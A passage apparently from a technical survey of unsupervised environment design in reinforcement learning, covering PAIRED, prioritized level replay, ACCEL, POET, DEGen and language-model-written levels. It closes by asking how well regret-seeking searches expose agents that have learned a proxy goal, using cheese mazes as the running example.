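| Mazes with a budget of 25 walls | 0.24 | 0.59 (entropy bonus, protagonist imitates antagonist) | 0.64 (robust PLR) |
| Mazes with a budget of 0 to 60 walls | 0.21 | 0.52 (entropy bonus) | 0.61 (ACCEL) |
| Car racing | 26 | 641 (entropy bonus, both agents imitate each other) | 531 (robust PLR) |

The entropy bonus seems to account for most of the improvement. In the 25-wall mazes, the bonus alone raised the success rate to 0.45, while imitation alone gave 0.18, no better than the original PAIRED. In car racing, the bonus alone raised the average return from 26 to 498. So part of PAIRED's poor record came from a setting that earlier experiments had left at zero. But the best combination differed from task to task, and finding it took a lot of tuning.

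Imitation makes the regret estimate less useful as a test, because the estimate depends on the two agents behaving differently and imitation makes them more alike. Copying the antagonist could correct the protagonist if the antagonist pursues the true goal, but if the antagonist has learned a proxy goal, copying could spread that goal to the protagonist and hide it from the adversary.

In a later comparison on the mazes with up to 60 walls, Mediratta and colleagues combined imitation with random editing. This version of PAIRED solved 79% of the test mazes on average, compared with 75% for ACCEL, a difference within the margin of error. It came closer than other versions to matching competing methods on the mazes. It kept PAIRED's two agents and regret estimate but dropped the method's most distinctive part, the network that builds levels.

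PAIRED remains the starting point of the field, and *PACE* (2026) calls it the first principled approach to UED. But Mead and colleagues report that methods with a learned level builder still tend to lose to those that replay stored levels. They attribute this to late and sparse rewards for the builder and too little variety in its levels. They nevertheless expect learned builders to become necessary in larger environments, where random generation rarely produces the most useful levels. In small mazes, random generation finds enough good levels if the training program keeps a record of them. Jiang and colleagues found that prioritized level replay, which does this without an antagonist or a learned builder, surpassed PAIRED with well under 250 million training steps, even when PAIRED had 3 billion.

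## Prioritized level replay: keeping the levels where the agent falls short

Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels at random, scores each one on how the agent's attempt went, and replays the levels with high scores for more training. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel designed it in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2021) for environments where the experimenter cannot control what the level generator produces. It requires only a way to identify and reload a level, such as a seed, so it works on unmodified Procgen games. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses the same replay formula to choose its training levels.

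### How a level gets replayed

Before each episode, the program decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one. The agent plays the level and learns from the attempt. The program then records the level's score and the episode number.

If there are only a few hundred training levels, the program can keep a score for all of them. If the supply is unlimited, it keeps a fixed-size buffer of levels. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang and colleagues used buffers of 4,000 mazes and 8,000 racing tracks.

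Each stored level's chance of being the next replay combines two shares:

replay probability = (1 − ρ) × score share + ρ × staleness share

The score share depends on the level's rank, where the highest score has rank 1:

score share = (1/rank)^(1/β) ÷ the sum of (1/rank)^(1/β) over all stored levels

The temperature β controls how strongly replay favors the top ranks, and a lower temperature favors them more. The staleness share depends on how long ago the agent last played the level:

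staleness share = episodes since last played ÷ the sum of those numbers over all stored levels

Staleness matters because a score describes the agent as it was when it last played the level. Replaying levels the agent hasn't played recently updates their scores. The staleness coefficient ρ sets how much weight staleness gets.

Suppose the buffer holds four levels, with β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, the settings from the maze experiments in the later paper:

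| Level | Score | Rank | Episodes since last played | Score share | Staleness share | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 10 | 0.881 | 0.10 | 0.647 |
| B | 0.55 | 2 | 30 | 0.087 | 0.30 | 0.151 |
| C | 0.30 | 3 | 20 | 0.023 | 0.20 | 0.076 |
| D | 0.05 | 4 | 40 | 0.009 | 0.40 | 0.126 |

For level A, the calculation is 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.647. A's score is only slightly higher than B's, but its score share is ten times as large because the shares depend only on rank. D has the lowest score but comes up more often than C because the agent played it less recently.

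When the buffer is full, a new level can replace the stored level with the lowest replay probability if the new level has a higher score (Jiang, 2023, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*). In the example, a new level with a score of 0.40 would replace C, while D would stay until a replay reset its staleness.

The formula needs both the score share and the staleness share. On Procgen, Jiang found that replaying by either alone did considerably worse than sampling the training levels uniformly. These experiments used β = 0.1, which would give the top level in a buffer of four 99.9% of the score share. Without the staleness share, the agent would play almost nothing else until that level's score fell.

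### Three ways to score an attempt

All three of the usual scores rely on the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward. At step t, its prediction error is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the reward at that step, V(s_t) is the critic's prediction in the current situation, and γ is the discount factor. A positive error means that the step went better than the critic had predicted. The program adds up the errors from step t to the end of the episode, T, with less weight on later ones:

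A_t = Σ (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k, for k from t to T

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, helps set how fast the weights shrink. If γ and λ are both 1, the critic's predictions for later steps cancel out, so A_t is the return the agent received from step t onward minus the return the critic predicted at step t.

The original score is the average size of the value-prediction error, whatever its sign:

value error = average over the episode of |A_t|

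Prioritized level replay scores a level by the size of the critic's prediction errors, without estimating the best achievable return. Jiang and colleagues chose this score because they expected it to pick out levels at the limit of the agent's ability. In those levels the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the critic keeps getting its predictions wrong. In levels far beyond the agent's ability, the critic soon learns to predict failure, and the error is small.

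This makes sense for training but is awkward for someone looking for failures, because a level that the agent always fails drops in the ranking once the critic has learned to expect the failure.

The later paper introduced two scores that come closer to regret. Positive value loss counts only the errors where things went better than predicted:

positive value loss = average over the episode of max(A_t, 0)

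It treats the return the agent has just achieved as the best achievable return, and the critic's prediction as what the agent usually gets. Maximum Monte Carlo instead uses R_max, the highest return the agent has achieved in that level at any point in training:

maximum Monte Carlo = average over the episode of (R_max − V(s_t))

Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese in three tries out of ten and the critic correctly predicts a return of 0.3 throughout the maze. With no discounting and λ = 1, the scores after one attempt are:

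| What happened | Value error | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse reached the cheese | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| It failed this time but has succeeded before | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| It failed and has never succeeded | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The true regret is 0.7. Maximum Monte Carlo estimates this correctly after the mouse has succeeded at least once, while positive value loss depends on how the latest attempt went. If the mouse has not yet succeeded, neither score shows that the maze is solvable.

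That makes the corner mouse hard to find. In a maze where it has never touched the cheese, its regret may be 1, yet both scores rank the maze near the bottom. A single accidental success during training would be enough for the maximum Monte Carlo score to reflect the gap. Mead and colleagues also point out that parts of a level the agent never observes have no effect on scores that average over its path.

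### The Procgen results

Jiang and colleagues tested PLR with the value-error score on all 16 Procgen games. For each game, they trained agents on 200 levels for 25 million steps and tested them on 100 unseen levels, with ten training runs per method. PLR raised the average test return by 28% over uniform sampling, and the improvement was statistically significant in 10 games. The best earlier method, UCB-DrAC, which alters the images the agent sees during training, raised it by 30%. Combining the two methods raised it by 76%, a record at the time.

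The gains varied widely between games. The return in BigFish almost tripled, from 3.7 to 10.9, while CoinRun went from 8.6 to 8.8 and the maze game stayed at 5.5. Scoring levels by how uncertain the policy was about its next move improved results in some games and worsened them in others.

The researchers also tried PLR on grid worlds whose levels come in known grades of difficulty. PLR had no access to the grades, but it moved towards harder levels as training went on. In one of these environments, a useful order emerged only after about 4,000 updates. Even so, agents trained with PLR on 6,000 levels of that environment did better on average than agents trained on levels sampled uniformly from all of the roughly four billion. Each average covers only three training runs.

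In *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for such gains. The critic can predict returns in a training level very accurately only if the network can recognize that level. A network that recognizes its training levels can memorize a solution for each, and those solutions don't help in new levels. PLR limits this memorization by playing levels with small prediction errors less often. In their Procgen experiments, replay by value error improved test returns much more than training returns, which fits the explanation. The explanation also implies that a small prediction error is not good evidence of skill, since the network may just have memorized the level.

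### Replay and PAIRED as one family

PLR had no theory behind it at first, while PAIRED had a theorem about minimax regret. Jiang and colleagues connected the two by describing UED methods as combinations of a generator, which makes new levels, and a curator, which picks stored levels for replay:

| Generator | Without a curator | With a curator |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Domain randomization | PLR |
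| Learned, seeks high regret | PAIRED | REPAIRED |

A new method, REPAIRED (Replay-Enhanced PAIRED), filled the table's empty cell. The framework also revealed a weakness in PLR. Even if PLR's curator picks the levels with the highest regret, the agent still trains on the generator's random levels, which can move it towards a different policy.

An example from their appendix shows how this can happen. There are two unusual levels among many ordinary ones. One specialist policy gets a reward of 1 in the first unusual level and nothing anywhere else, and a second specialist does the same in the other. An agent that switches between the two specialists at random has a regret of 0.5 in each unusual level, the smallest maximum regret possible.

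There are also two compromise policies, each of which earns slightly more than 0.5 in one unusual level, nothing in the other, and slightly more than 0.25 in every ordinary level. If half the training episodes are replays of the unusual levels and half are random draws, the compromises earn a little more on average than the specialists. An agent that switches between the compromises is therefore at equilibrium, but its largest regret is almost 0.75. If it trained only on the replayed levels, it would switch to the specialists, because they would earn twice as much as the compromises.

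Robust PLR fixes this by training the agent only on replayed levels. The agent still plays each new random level, but only so that the program can score it.

The proof compares a policy's average return over all training episodes with its average return over the replays. Let p be the share of training episodes that are replays, and let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. For any policy, the two averages differ by at most (1 − p)B. At a Nash equilibrium, no other policy does better than the agent's over all training episodes. Another policy can therefore do better on the replays by at most 2(1 − p)B, because the averages can differ by up to (1 − p)B for each of the two policies. Since the curator replays the levels where the agent's regret is highest, the agent's maximum regret is at most 2(1 − p)B above the lowest maximum regret that any policy can achieve.

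For the mouse, B is 1. If half of its training episodes are replays, the bound is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. The bound falls to 0.1 with 95% replays and to 0 with robust PLR. With a bound of 0, the agent has a minimax regret policy, and the success-or-failure theorem from the PAIRED paper also applies to it.

### How much the guarantee is worth

The proof assumes that the curator has access to the true regret and can choose any level in the level space. In practice, the curator has only an estimate of regret and can choose only from the levels in its buffer. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that, as with PAIRED, training may never reach an equilibrium.

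In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) tried to close this last gap. Their method learns the replay probabilities by gradient steps, with a bonus for spreading them over many levels, and they prove that it converges to a locally optimal policy. It beat earlier methods in two of three environments, although the version they tested drops some of the proof's assumptions because it performed better without them. The proof also gives no guarantee for levels outside a fixed, finite set. They observe that replay methods tend to work best in practice when the agent also trains on some random levels, which robust PLR prevents.

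Even a perfect minimax regret search can get stuck on levels that teach the agent nothing. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate this with T-shaped mazes. The agent has to turn left or right at the junction, with no way to observe which side the goal is on. The right turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1, so guessing averages 0. The best policy for each maze earns 1, so guessing has a regret of 1, and training cannot reduce it for both goal positions. Solving an ordinary maze earns 0.9, so the regret there is at most 0.9. The search therefore keeps choosing T-mazes and may never return to ordinary mazes that the agent could still learn to solve.

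Someone who looked at the top of the buffer for evidence about the agent's goals would find the T-mazes, where the agent fails because it lacks information, not because it has a wrong goal or lacks skill. Beukman and colleagues propose a method that holds the agent's behaviour fixed in such levels and continues the search among the others, which would also help a tester.

### Mazes and racing tracks again

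Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on mazes with up to 25 walls and on the car racing game. They used maximum Monte Carlo as the score in the mazes and positive value loss on the tracks, and replayed levels in half of the episodes. The table gives average returns over ten training runs on test levels that the agents had never seen:

| Method | Eight types of test maze | Twenty Formula One tracks |
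|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

The car racing result is the more convincing evidence for robust PLR. Robust PLR beat ordinary PLR by a wide margin with the same amount of driving and half as many network updates. It also tended to have higher minimum returns, which fits its aim of limiting the worst case.

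In the mazes, the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 is within the margin of error. Robust PLR was significantly better, with an average return of 0.7, only after it had trained for twice as many steps, which gave it as many updates as ordinary PLR. So in the mazes "less data" meant that the agent learned from fewer attempts, though it spent no less time in the simulator.

Replay takes longer than random sampling. On the same type of processor, 250 million maze steps took about 40 hours with domain randomization, 100 with the PLR variants and 160 with the PAIRED variants.

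Drawing levels at random works better than training a network to build hard ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because regret in these environments depends on only a few features of a level. If so, a modest number of random draws will include plenty of hard levels, and the program only has to pick them out.

### What a tester can learn from the buffer

A level buffer is a convenient starting point for a probe because each entry is a complete level that the tester can reload. If the environment exposes its parameters, the tester can also edit the level, for example by moving the cheese in a maze without changing the walls. With only a seed, the tester can replay the level and watch the agent fail but can't edit it this way.

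The buffer is also a biased sample of the agent's failures because it over-represents levels with high scores. The number of stored mazes with the cheese far from the corner is therefore a poor guide to how often the agent would miss the cheese in use. Garcin and colleagues found a related problem in training, where UED methods that generate new levels shift the training distribution so far that agents can do worse on the levels the designer cares about.

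The buffer's contents change as the agent learns. If the agent trains on a level until it succeeds there, the level's score falls and the level eventually drops out of the buffer. This is useful for training, but a tester who inspects the buffer at the end will see few traces of faults the agent has overcome. Some of the scores will also be out of date, because they describe an earlier version of the agent. The tester should at least have the finished agent replay every stored level. A buffer can also be too small. In one of the grid worlds that Jiang studied, PLR lost its advantage over uniform sampling when the buffer held only 500 levels, but kept it with larger buffers.

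A score can also reflect the state of the network more than the level. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents with PLR for two billion steps in Kinetix, a large space of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex setting, positive value loss stayed high even though the agents rarely solved the replayed levels. Learnability was also low. It is defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level, so it peaks when the agent succeeds half the time.

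Over the same period, the critic got worse at predicting which levels the agent would do well on. Since positive value loss measures how far the agent's returns exceed the critic's predictions, a critic that underestimates returns will produce high scores even where the agent has no special weakness. Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't show that this happened, and they say that their measurements don't establish a cause.

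They tested a remedy that limited the size of the critic's weights and had the critic predict a distribution over ranges of values instead of a single number. Agents trained this way solved more levels, including levels designed by people and not used in training. The replay rule stayed the same, but positive value loss fell and the program replayed different levels. Episodes in those levels were shorter, although the levels contained roughly as many shapes and joints as before. For a tester, this means two buffers can differ because one network trained more smoothly than the other. The evidence comes from one environment and one training algorithm.

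*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) addresses stalled learning in Kinetix differently, by running far more copies of the environment at once. This kept agents improving for much longer.

Researchers are also moving toward scores that measure failure less directly. *PACE* keeps the level buffer but scores a level by how much training on it changes the agent's parameters. This may be a good guide to which levels the agent can learn from next. But if a corner mouse's parameters have stopped changing, every maze where it ignores the cheese could get a low score.

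A more basic limit is that the program can't store a level it has never drawn. Suppose one random maze in a thousand has the cheese away from the corner, and the program draws 100,000 mazes. About 100 of them will have the cheese away from the corner, and with a good scoring method the program could replay these many times, which is an advantage over domain randomization. If the share is one in ten million, the chance of drawing even one is about 1%. In the original CoinRun, the chance is zero. Editing stored levels can help with rare cases, but only if the editor can change the relevant factor, such as the cheese's position.

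## ACCEL and its successors: editing and writing levels

Prioritized level replay can only keep levels that a random generator draws. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) eased this limit with ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which makes small changes to levels already in the buffer. ACCEL keeps high-scoring levels and adds edited copies of them, while dropping low-scoring levels.

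In the maze experiments, about four rounds in five are replays. A replay round has four steps:

1. The program picks a stored maze with the usual replay formula, and the agent plays it and learns from the attempt.
2. The program copies the maze and makes five random edits, which can add walls, remove walls or move the goal.
3. The agent plays the edited copy without learning from it.
4. The program scores both mazes by positive value loss and stores the copy if its score is high enough.

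In the other rounds, the program generates a new level and scores it. In the main version, these levels are empty rooms, so every wall comes from an edit.

ACCEL assumes that a small edit usually changes a level's regret only a little. If so, the neighbours of a high-regret level tend to have high regret too, and ACCEL does not have to find each of them by chance. The agent trains only on replayed levels, so ACCEL inherits robust PLR's minimax regret guarantee and the assumptions behind it.

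### Three rounds of edits

Suppose the buffer holds the empty room on the left, with the mouse (M) at the bottom left and the cheese (C) at the top right. Three rounds of edits could produce these mazes, where # is a wall:

```
Start         Round 1       Round 2       Round 3
. . . . C     . . . . C     . . . . C     C . . . .
. . . . .     . . . . .     . . . . .     . . . . .
. . . . .     . # # # .     # # # # .     # # # # .
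. . . . .     . . . . .     . . . . .     . . . . .
M . . . .     M . . . .     M . . . .     M . . . .
```

The first round adds three walls. The mouse reaches the cheese in six tries out of ten, so regret is 0.4 and the program stores the maze. The mouse practises there and improves. The second round closes the left-hand gap, and the success rate falls to 0.3. Regret is now 0.7, and the program stores this maze too. If the edit had also closed the right-hand gap, regret would have been 0 and the program would have dropped the maze.

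After more practice, the mouse gets through the gap reliably. The third round moves the cheese to the top-left corner. A mouse looking for the cheese now needs 12 moves instead of 8 and may sometimes fail. The corner mouse goes through the gap and up to the empty top-right corner every time, so its regret is 1. In the earlier mazes, the two mice could behave identically.

The third maze is a good probe because it differs from its parent only in the position of the cheese. The parent shows that the mouse can get through the gap, so a tester can use that maze as a control instead of building one. In real ACCEL families, a parent and its copy differ in more ways because each round makes several edits, but they are still much more alike than two unrelated mazes.

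ACCEL could easily discard this maze, because the maze's positive value loss is low or zero unless the corner mouse touches the cheese by accident.

Parker-Holder and colleagues traced one maze through 63 generations. They tested four versions of the agent, saved at different points in training. All four could solve the maze from generation 27, but only the two latest did well on the one from generation 63.

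### What editing added

The table shows average success rates on 12 test mazes and average returns on six test courses for a simulated two-legged walker. The maze results come from five training runs per method and the walking results from ten.

| Method | Mazes | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEL, starting from simple levels | 0.90 | 203 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 0.88 | 141 |
| Robust PLR | 0.71 | 103 |
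| Domain randomization | 0.62 | 61 |
| PAIRED | 0.39 | −3 |
| Return-minimizing adversary | 0.05 | −6 |

Starting from simple levels made little difference in the mazes but a large difference in the walking task, where many random courses are too hard for a beginner to learn from. ACCEL's success rate depends on the setup and was lower in later comparisons by Mediratta and colleagues.

The edits seem to account for most of the gain. In a shorter experiment, ACCEL solved 79% of the test mazes, but only 58% when it drew extra random mazes instead of making edits. When a network learned to choose edits with high scores, ACCEL solved 74%, no better than with random edits.

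The agents also solved some mazes much larger than those they had trained on. In mazes of 51 by 51 squares, ACCEL's agents succeeded in 53% of attempts and robust PLR's in 25%. Successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall. At 101 by 101 squares, the rates were 8% and 4%.

Edited levels can be close variants of one another, which is a drawback for testers. In a small game with lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a buffer of 4,000 levels that took in no new random levels with a buffer of 10,000 that did. In the smaller buffer, descendants of ten starting levels made up a larger share of the highest-scoring levels, and the agent did worse. A hundred failures found in such a buffer might include only a few distinct ones.

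### POET: a separate agent for every course

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) had already evolved courses for the two-legged walker, together with a population of agents. Each course has its own agent, which trains only there. When that agent does well, the program can copy the course and change the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, its stairs or the roughness of the ground. It keeps a copy only if an agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, and gives priority to copies that differ most from existing courses. It also tests agents on one another's courses, and replaces a course's agent with another that does better there.

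Some of the resulting courses were too hard to learn from scratch. The researchers chose three and trained new agents on each one five times. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while POET's own agents exceeded the 230 needed to count as solving a course. The new agents had learned to stop in front of obstacles, because falling costs 100 points.

ACCEL trains a single agent on one graphics processor, whereas POET needed 256 processor cores. Parker-Holder and colleagues report that ACCEL used less than 0.5% as many simulated steps as POET and still produced courses in POET's hardest category. ACCEL's agents completed 12% of new courses in that category, compared with 1% for robust PLR.

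ACCEL's agents did much worse on the settings of six courses that POET had solved, with average success rates of 12% or less. But each POET agent had practised on one fixed course, while ACCEL's agents met a new random course with the same settings every time. Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledge that POET's specialists may solve courses that a single general agent cannot.

ACCEL is more useful than POET for testing a particular agent, because all the failures it finds belong to that agent. POET's lower score limit is also a problem. It excludes courses that are far too hard without anyone having to check that they are solvable, but a similar limit in the cheese maze would remove every level where the corner mouse always gets 0.

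Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, concede that the original algorithm still struggled to balance creativity with optimization.

### DEGen: a maze that appears as the agent walks

ACCEL edits levels at random, which works less well when only a few combinations of features matter. Mead and colleagues illustrate this with mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, because the door isn't in its way. The maze gets much harder only when the door blocks every route to the goal, so difficulty jumps instead of rising smoothly as ACCEL assumes.

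DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation) trains a generator to build the maze while the agent is inside it. The maze starts blank. Before each move, the generator fills in only the squares that have just come into the agent's view, so it makes no choices about squares the agent never sees. Unlike PAIRED's adversary, this generator earns a share of its reward for each part of the agent's path, so it can more easily learn which choices helped.

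The generator's reward is a new regret estimate. To discourage impossible mazes, the program gives a score of zero to any maze the agent has never solved. This avoids a solvability check, but the program also gives zero to solvable mazes in which the corner mouse always fails.

Mead and colleagues trained agents in mazes of 13 by 13, 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 squares and tested them on hand-designed mazes, with eight training runs per method. DEGen roughly matched the replay methods in ordinary mazes. It did better than they did in mazes that required the key, and its lead grew with the size of the training mazes. However, the methods were compared by number of agent updates rather than training time, and training with DEGen took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

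DEGen also requires a way to identify which level parameters determine what the agent currently sees. This is easy in a grid but much harder in a three-dimensional game. A DEGen maze is awkward to reuse as a probe because the squares the first agent never saw were never generated, so someone has to fill them in before another agent can explore them.

### Language models that write levels

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Konstantinos Mitsides, Maxence Faldor and Antoine Cully replaced the level's parameters with a computer program. Their system, DiCode, trains agents for Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight creatures on successively deeper floors. A language model writes Python code that sets up the world and the agent's equipment, changes some of the rules and defines a goal for the level.

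DiCode builds on levels that the agent solves at least half the time and that have no successful offspring yet. It chooses among them in proportion to learnability, which favors success rates near one half. A language model receives a description of the chosen level and the agent's results, describes a new level in words and then writes the code for it. In one case, it took a level with ready-made workstations and plenty of resources nearby, removed much of this help and extended the goal.

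A short trial run removes code that crashes, and the fixed game engine keeps the physics consistent. Neither guarantees that the agent can reach the goal, but an impossible level has a success rate of 0, so its learnability is 0 and it cannot become a parent.

After two billion steps, DiCode's agents had an average return of 48.55 in 1,024 new worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, ordinary training without a curriculum. DiCode's agents defeated one type of late-game enemy in 15% of episodes and another in 11%, while agents trained with the other methods never defeated either. The replay methods in this comparison could choose only among random seeds, which change the terrain but not the rules or the starting equipment. When Mitsides and colleagues let the language model choose only the goal, the return fell to 42.82, so most of the gain came from letting the model change the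 world as well.

Agents sometimes pursued the wrong goal because Craftax rewards simple things such as eating and collecting resources. Without an extra incentive, they collected these rewards and ignored the goal of the generated level. The language model then couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels whose goal the agent was ignoring. Mitsides and colleagues therefore added a bonus for completing the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the ordinary game.

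This resembles the problem of the two mice, but these agents had not misgeneralized, because the simple rewards were real and the agents were right to collect them. The bonus made success rates a better measure of skill by removing the conflict, but it did not show what an agent was pursuing.

In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write both the environments and the policies as Python code. Their system keeps a mixture of policies and selects new environments where the mixture has the lowest success rate. Because this criterion favors impossible levels, the researchers restrict the language model to helper functions that keep levels feasible, and they name minimax regret as a possible replacement for the criterion.

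In a simulated town new to the system, the mixture of driving policies had an average return of 0.71, compared with 0.62 for the latest policy alone. These averages cover only two runs. The policies are written as code, which helps testers because they can read it and look for a rule that sends the agent to a fixed location instead of the goal.

*SimWorld Studio* (2026) applies the same loop to three-dimensional worlds. A coding agent builds a batch of scenes, a second agent trains in them, and the coding agent uses the results to build the next batch. Agents trained this way outperformed agents trained in fixed environments.

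### SPADE: hints in place of a stronger agent

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, extended the idea to environments for language-model agents. In SPADE (Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments), one language model both writes environments and learns to solve them. It writes each environment as a complete program, with its own rules and rewards, and adds a hint. The hint may contain a key insight or a strategy but not the exact answer. The model then attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it:

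regret estimate = average return with the hint − average return without it

In one task, the average return rose from 0 to 1 with the hint, so the estimate was 1. In another, it rose from 0.30 to 0.65, so the estimate was 0.35. The hinted attempts take the place of PAIRED's antagonist. They are also evidence that the task is solvable, because the estimate can be high only if the model sometimes succeeds with the hint. If the model fails both with and without the hint, the estimate is about 0.

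The program also checks that the code runs. For tasks that use software tools, it tests the success criteria from several starting states, and a language model checks that the available tools can satisfy each criterion.

Regret makes up only 40% of the reward for writing an environment. The other 60% depends on the model's success rate without the hint and is highest when that rate is between 40% and 60%. An environment that the model always fails without the hint therefore loses much of its reward, even if the model always succeeds with it.

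Liu and colleagues tested their models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. Their largest model averaged 58.3 after training, compared with 50.2 before training and 53.0 for the best method with fixed environments. Training on tool tasks also raised its score by 5.7 points on one tool-use benchmark and 13.9 on another.

A hint could in principle help separate the two kinds of failure. If the corner mouse went straight to the cheese after being told that only the cheese earns a reward, its problem was probably not navigation. A hint about the route would help the clumsy mouse instead. SPADE's hints mix information about the task with advice on how to do it, so a large gap does not show which of the two was missing, and Liu and colleagues did not try to separate them.

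### What the generator may touch

A search can reach a revealing level only if the generator is able to change the feature that misled the agent. The methods differ greatly in this respect:

| Method | What the generator can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEL in mazes | Walls and the position of the goal | Grid size, rules and reward |
| POET and ACCEL in the walking task | Obstacles and rough ground | Direction of the course and reward |
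| DEGen | Maze layout, including the key and door | Rules and reward |
| DiCode | World, starting equipment, some rules and the level's goal | Game engine and Craftax's basic rewards |
| COvolve | Environment code | Basic task and the helper functions |
| SPADE | Rules, tasks and rewards | Program interface and the general type of task |

ACCEL's maze editor can move the cheese, which gives it a real advantage over random draws. Suppose that the original generator puts the cheese away from the corner in one maze out of ten million, but that one edit in ten moves the cheese. The chance that a round of five edits moves it at least once is then:

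1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Such mazes would appear constantly, and whether they survived would depend on the score. But an editor that could change only CoinRun's obstacles would never move the coin.

Writing environments as code removes much of this restriction. A language model that can rewrite CoinRun can also move the coin, but it may not do so, because these systems mainly prompt it for tasks of suitable difficulty. The person who used to choose the factors now has to write instructions that lead the model to choose them.

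None of these researchers searched for wrong goals, for example by training an agent with a known proxy goal and checking whether the generator exposed it. They measured how often agents solved mazes, how well they walked or drove, what they achieved in Craftax and how they scored on benchmarks. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, EnvGen, in similar terms, as one that adjusts game settings according to successes and failures so that new environments target the agent's weak skills.

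### Why large level spaces drift

Giving the generator more freedom also makes it easier to produce unrealistic levels. Even a maze of 13 by 13 squares has about 5 × 10⁵⁴ possible versions if any square can hold a wall. Jiang points out that as the space of levels grows, random sampling can become far less likely to find useful ones. A regret score can steer the search towards difficult levels, but it doesn't measure whether they resemble anything the agent will meet in use.

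*Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post, describes an agent that must find its way out of a cave. In real caves, plants tend to grow near the exit, while lava lies deep inside. A generator that can place tiles anywhere may put lava next to the exit because this is harder for the agent. An agent trained on such levels could learn to head for lava, a wrong goal that the search would have created rather than exposed.

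Drift can change which action is best. Jiang studied an agent that has to choose between an apple and a banana without knowing which is correct in the current level. The banana is correct more often in the intended environment, but a curriculum can over-represent levels where the apple is correct and so teach the agent to choose the apple. His method, SAMPLR, corrects the balance, but the designer has to know which parameters affect the right decision and how often each value occurs in the intended environment.

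Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of drift in *DRED*. ACCEL moved away from realistic levels early in training, even when its buffer started with them. They proposed a remedy that needs only a set of realistic levels, which they use to train a generative model that produces similar ones. Their agents' returns were 1.2 times those of the next best method on unseen levels, and two to three times those of the next best method on harder versions of the task.

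The newer systems are also designed to stay close to the intended task. DiCode spends 20% of its simulated steps in the ordinary game. SPADE's model is given documents from a large collection of text and code, mainly to keep the environments varied. Without them, a measure of variety fell from 0.68 to 0.04.

Keeping generated levels realistic can make wrong goals harder to find. If every maze in the starting set has the cheese in the top-right corner, a generative model trained on them will mostly keep it there, and a mouse that has learned to go to the corner will keep succeeding. An unconstrained generator can move the cheese, but it can also produce endless strange mazes in which any agent would fail. A maze that reveals a wrong goal breaks one pattern from training and keeps most of the others, but neither a regret score nor a model of realistic levels identifies which pattern to break.

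## Cheese mazes: a direct test on goal misgeneralization

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether a search for high regret can find and correct a wrong goal. They trained agents in mazes where pursuing a known proxy goal nearly always earned the same reward as pursuing the true goal, which was to reach the cheese. They measured how often the search selected the rare mazes where the rewards differed, and whether the trained agents went for the cheese.

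The experiments used two cheese mazes and a harder environment with keys and chests, where one version of the search did worse than random sampling. In the corner maze, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner. In the dish maze, the cheese is usually on a dish, which can be anywhere, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. Touching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that runs to an empty dish can no longer get the cheese.

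### Levels that can separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues first define which levels could reveal a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a level never discourages perfect pursuit of the proxy goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal. With C = 0, every level is one or the other. With a larger C, a level is neither if some of these policies fall short of the best return but none by more than C.

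In the corner maze, the classes work out as follows for C = 0:

| Position of the cheese | Can the mouse reach it? | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | Yes | Non-distinguishing | The shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese |
| Anywhere | No | Non-distinguishing | Every policy gets 0 |
| Away from the corner | Yes | Distinguishing | A mouse can pursue the corner perfectly and never touch the cheese |

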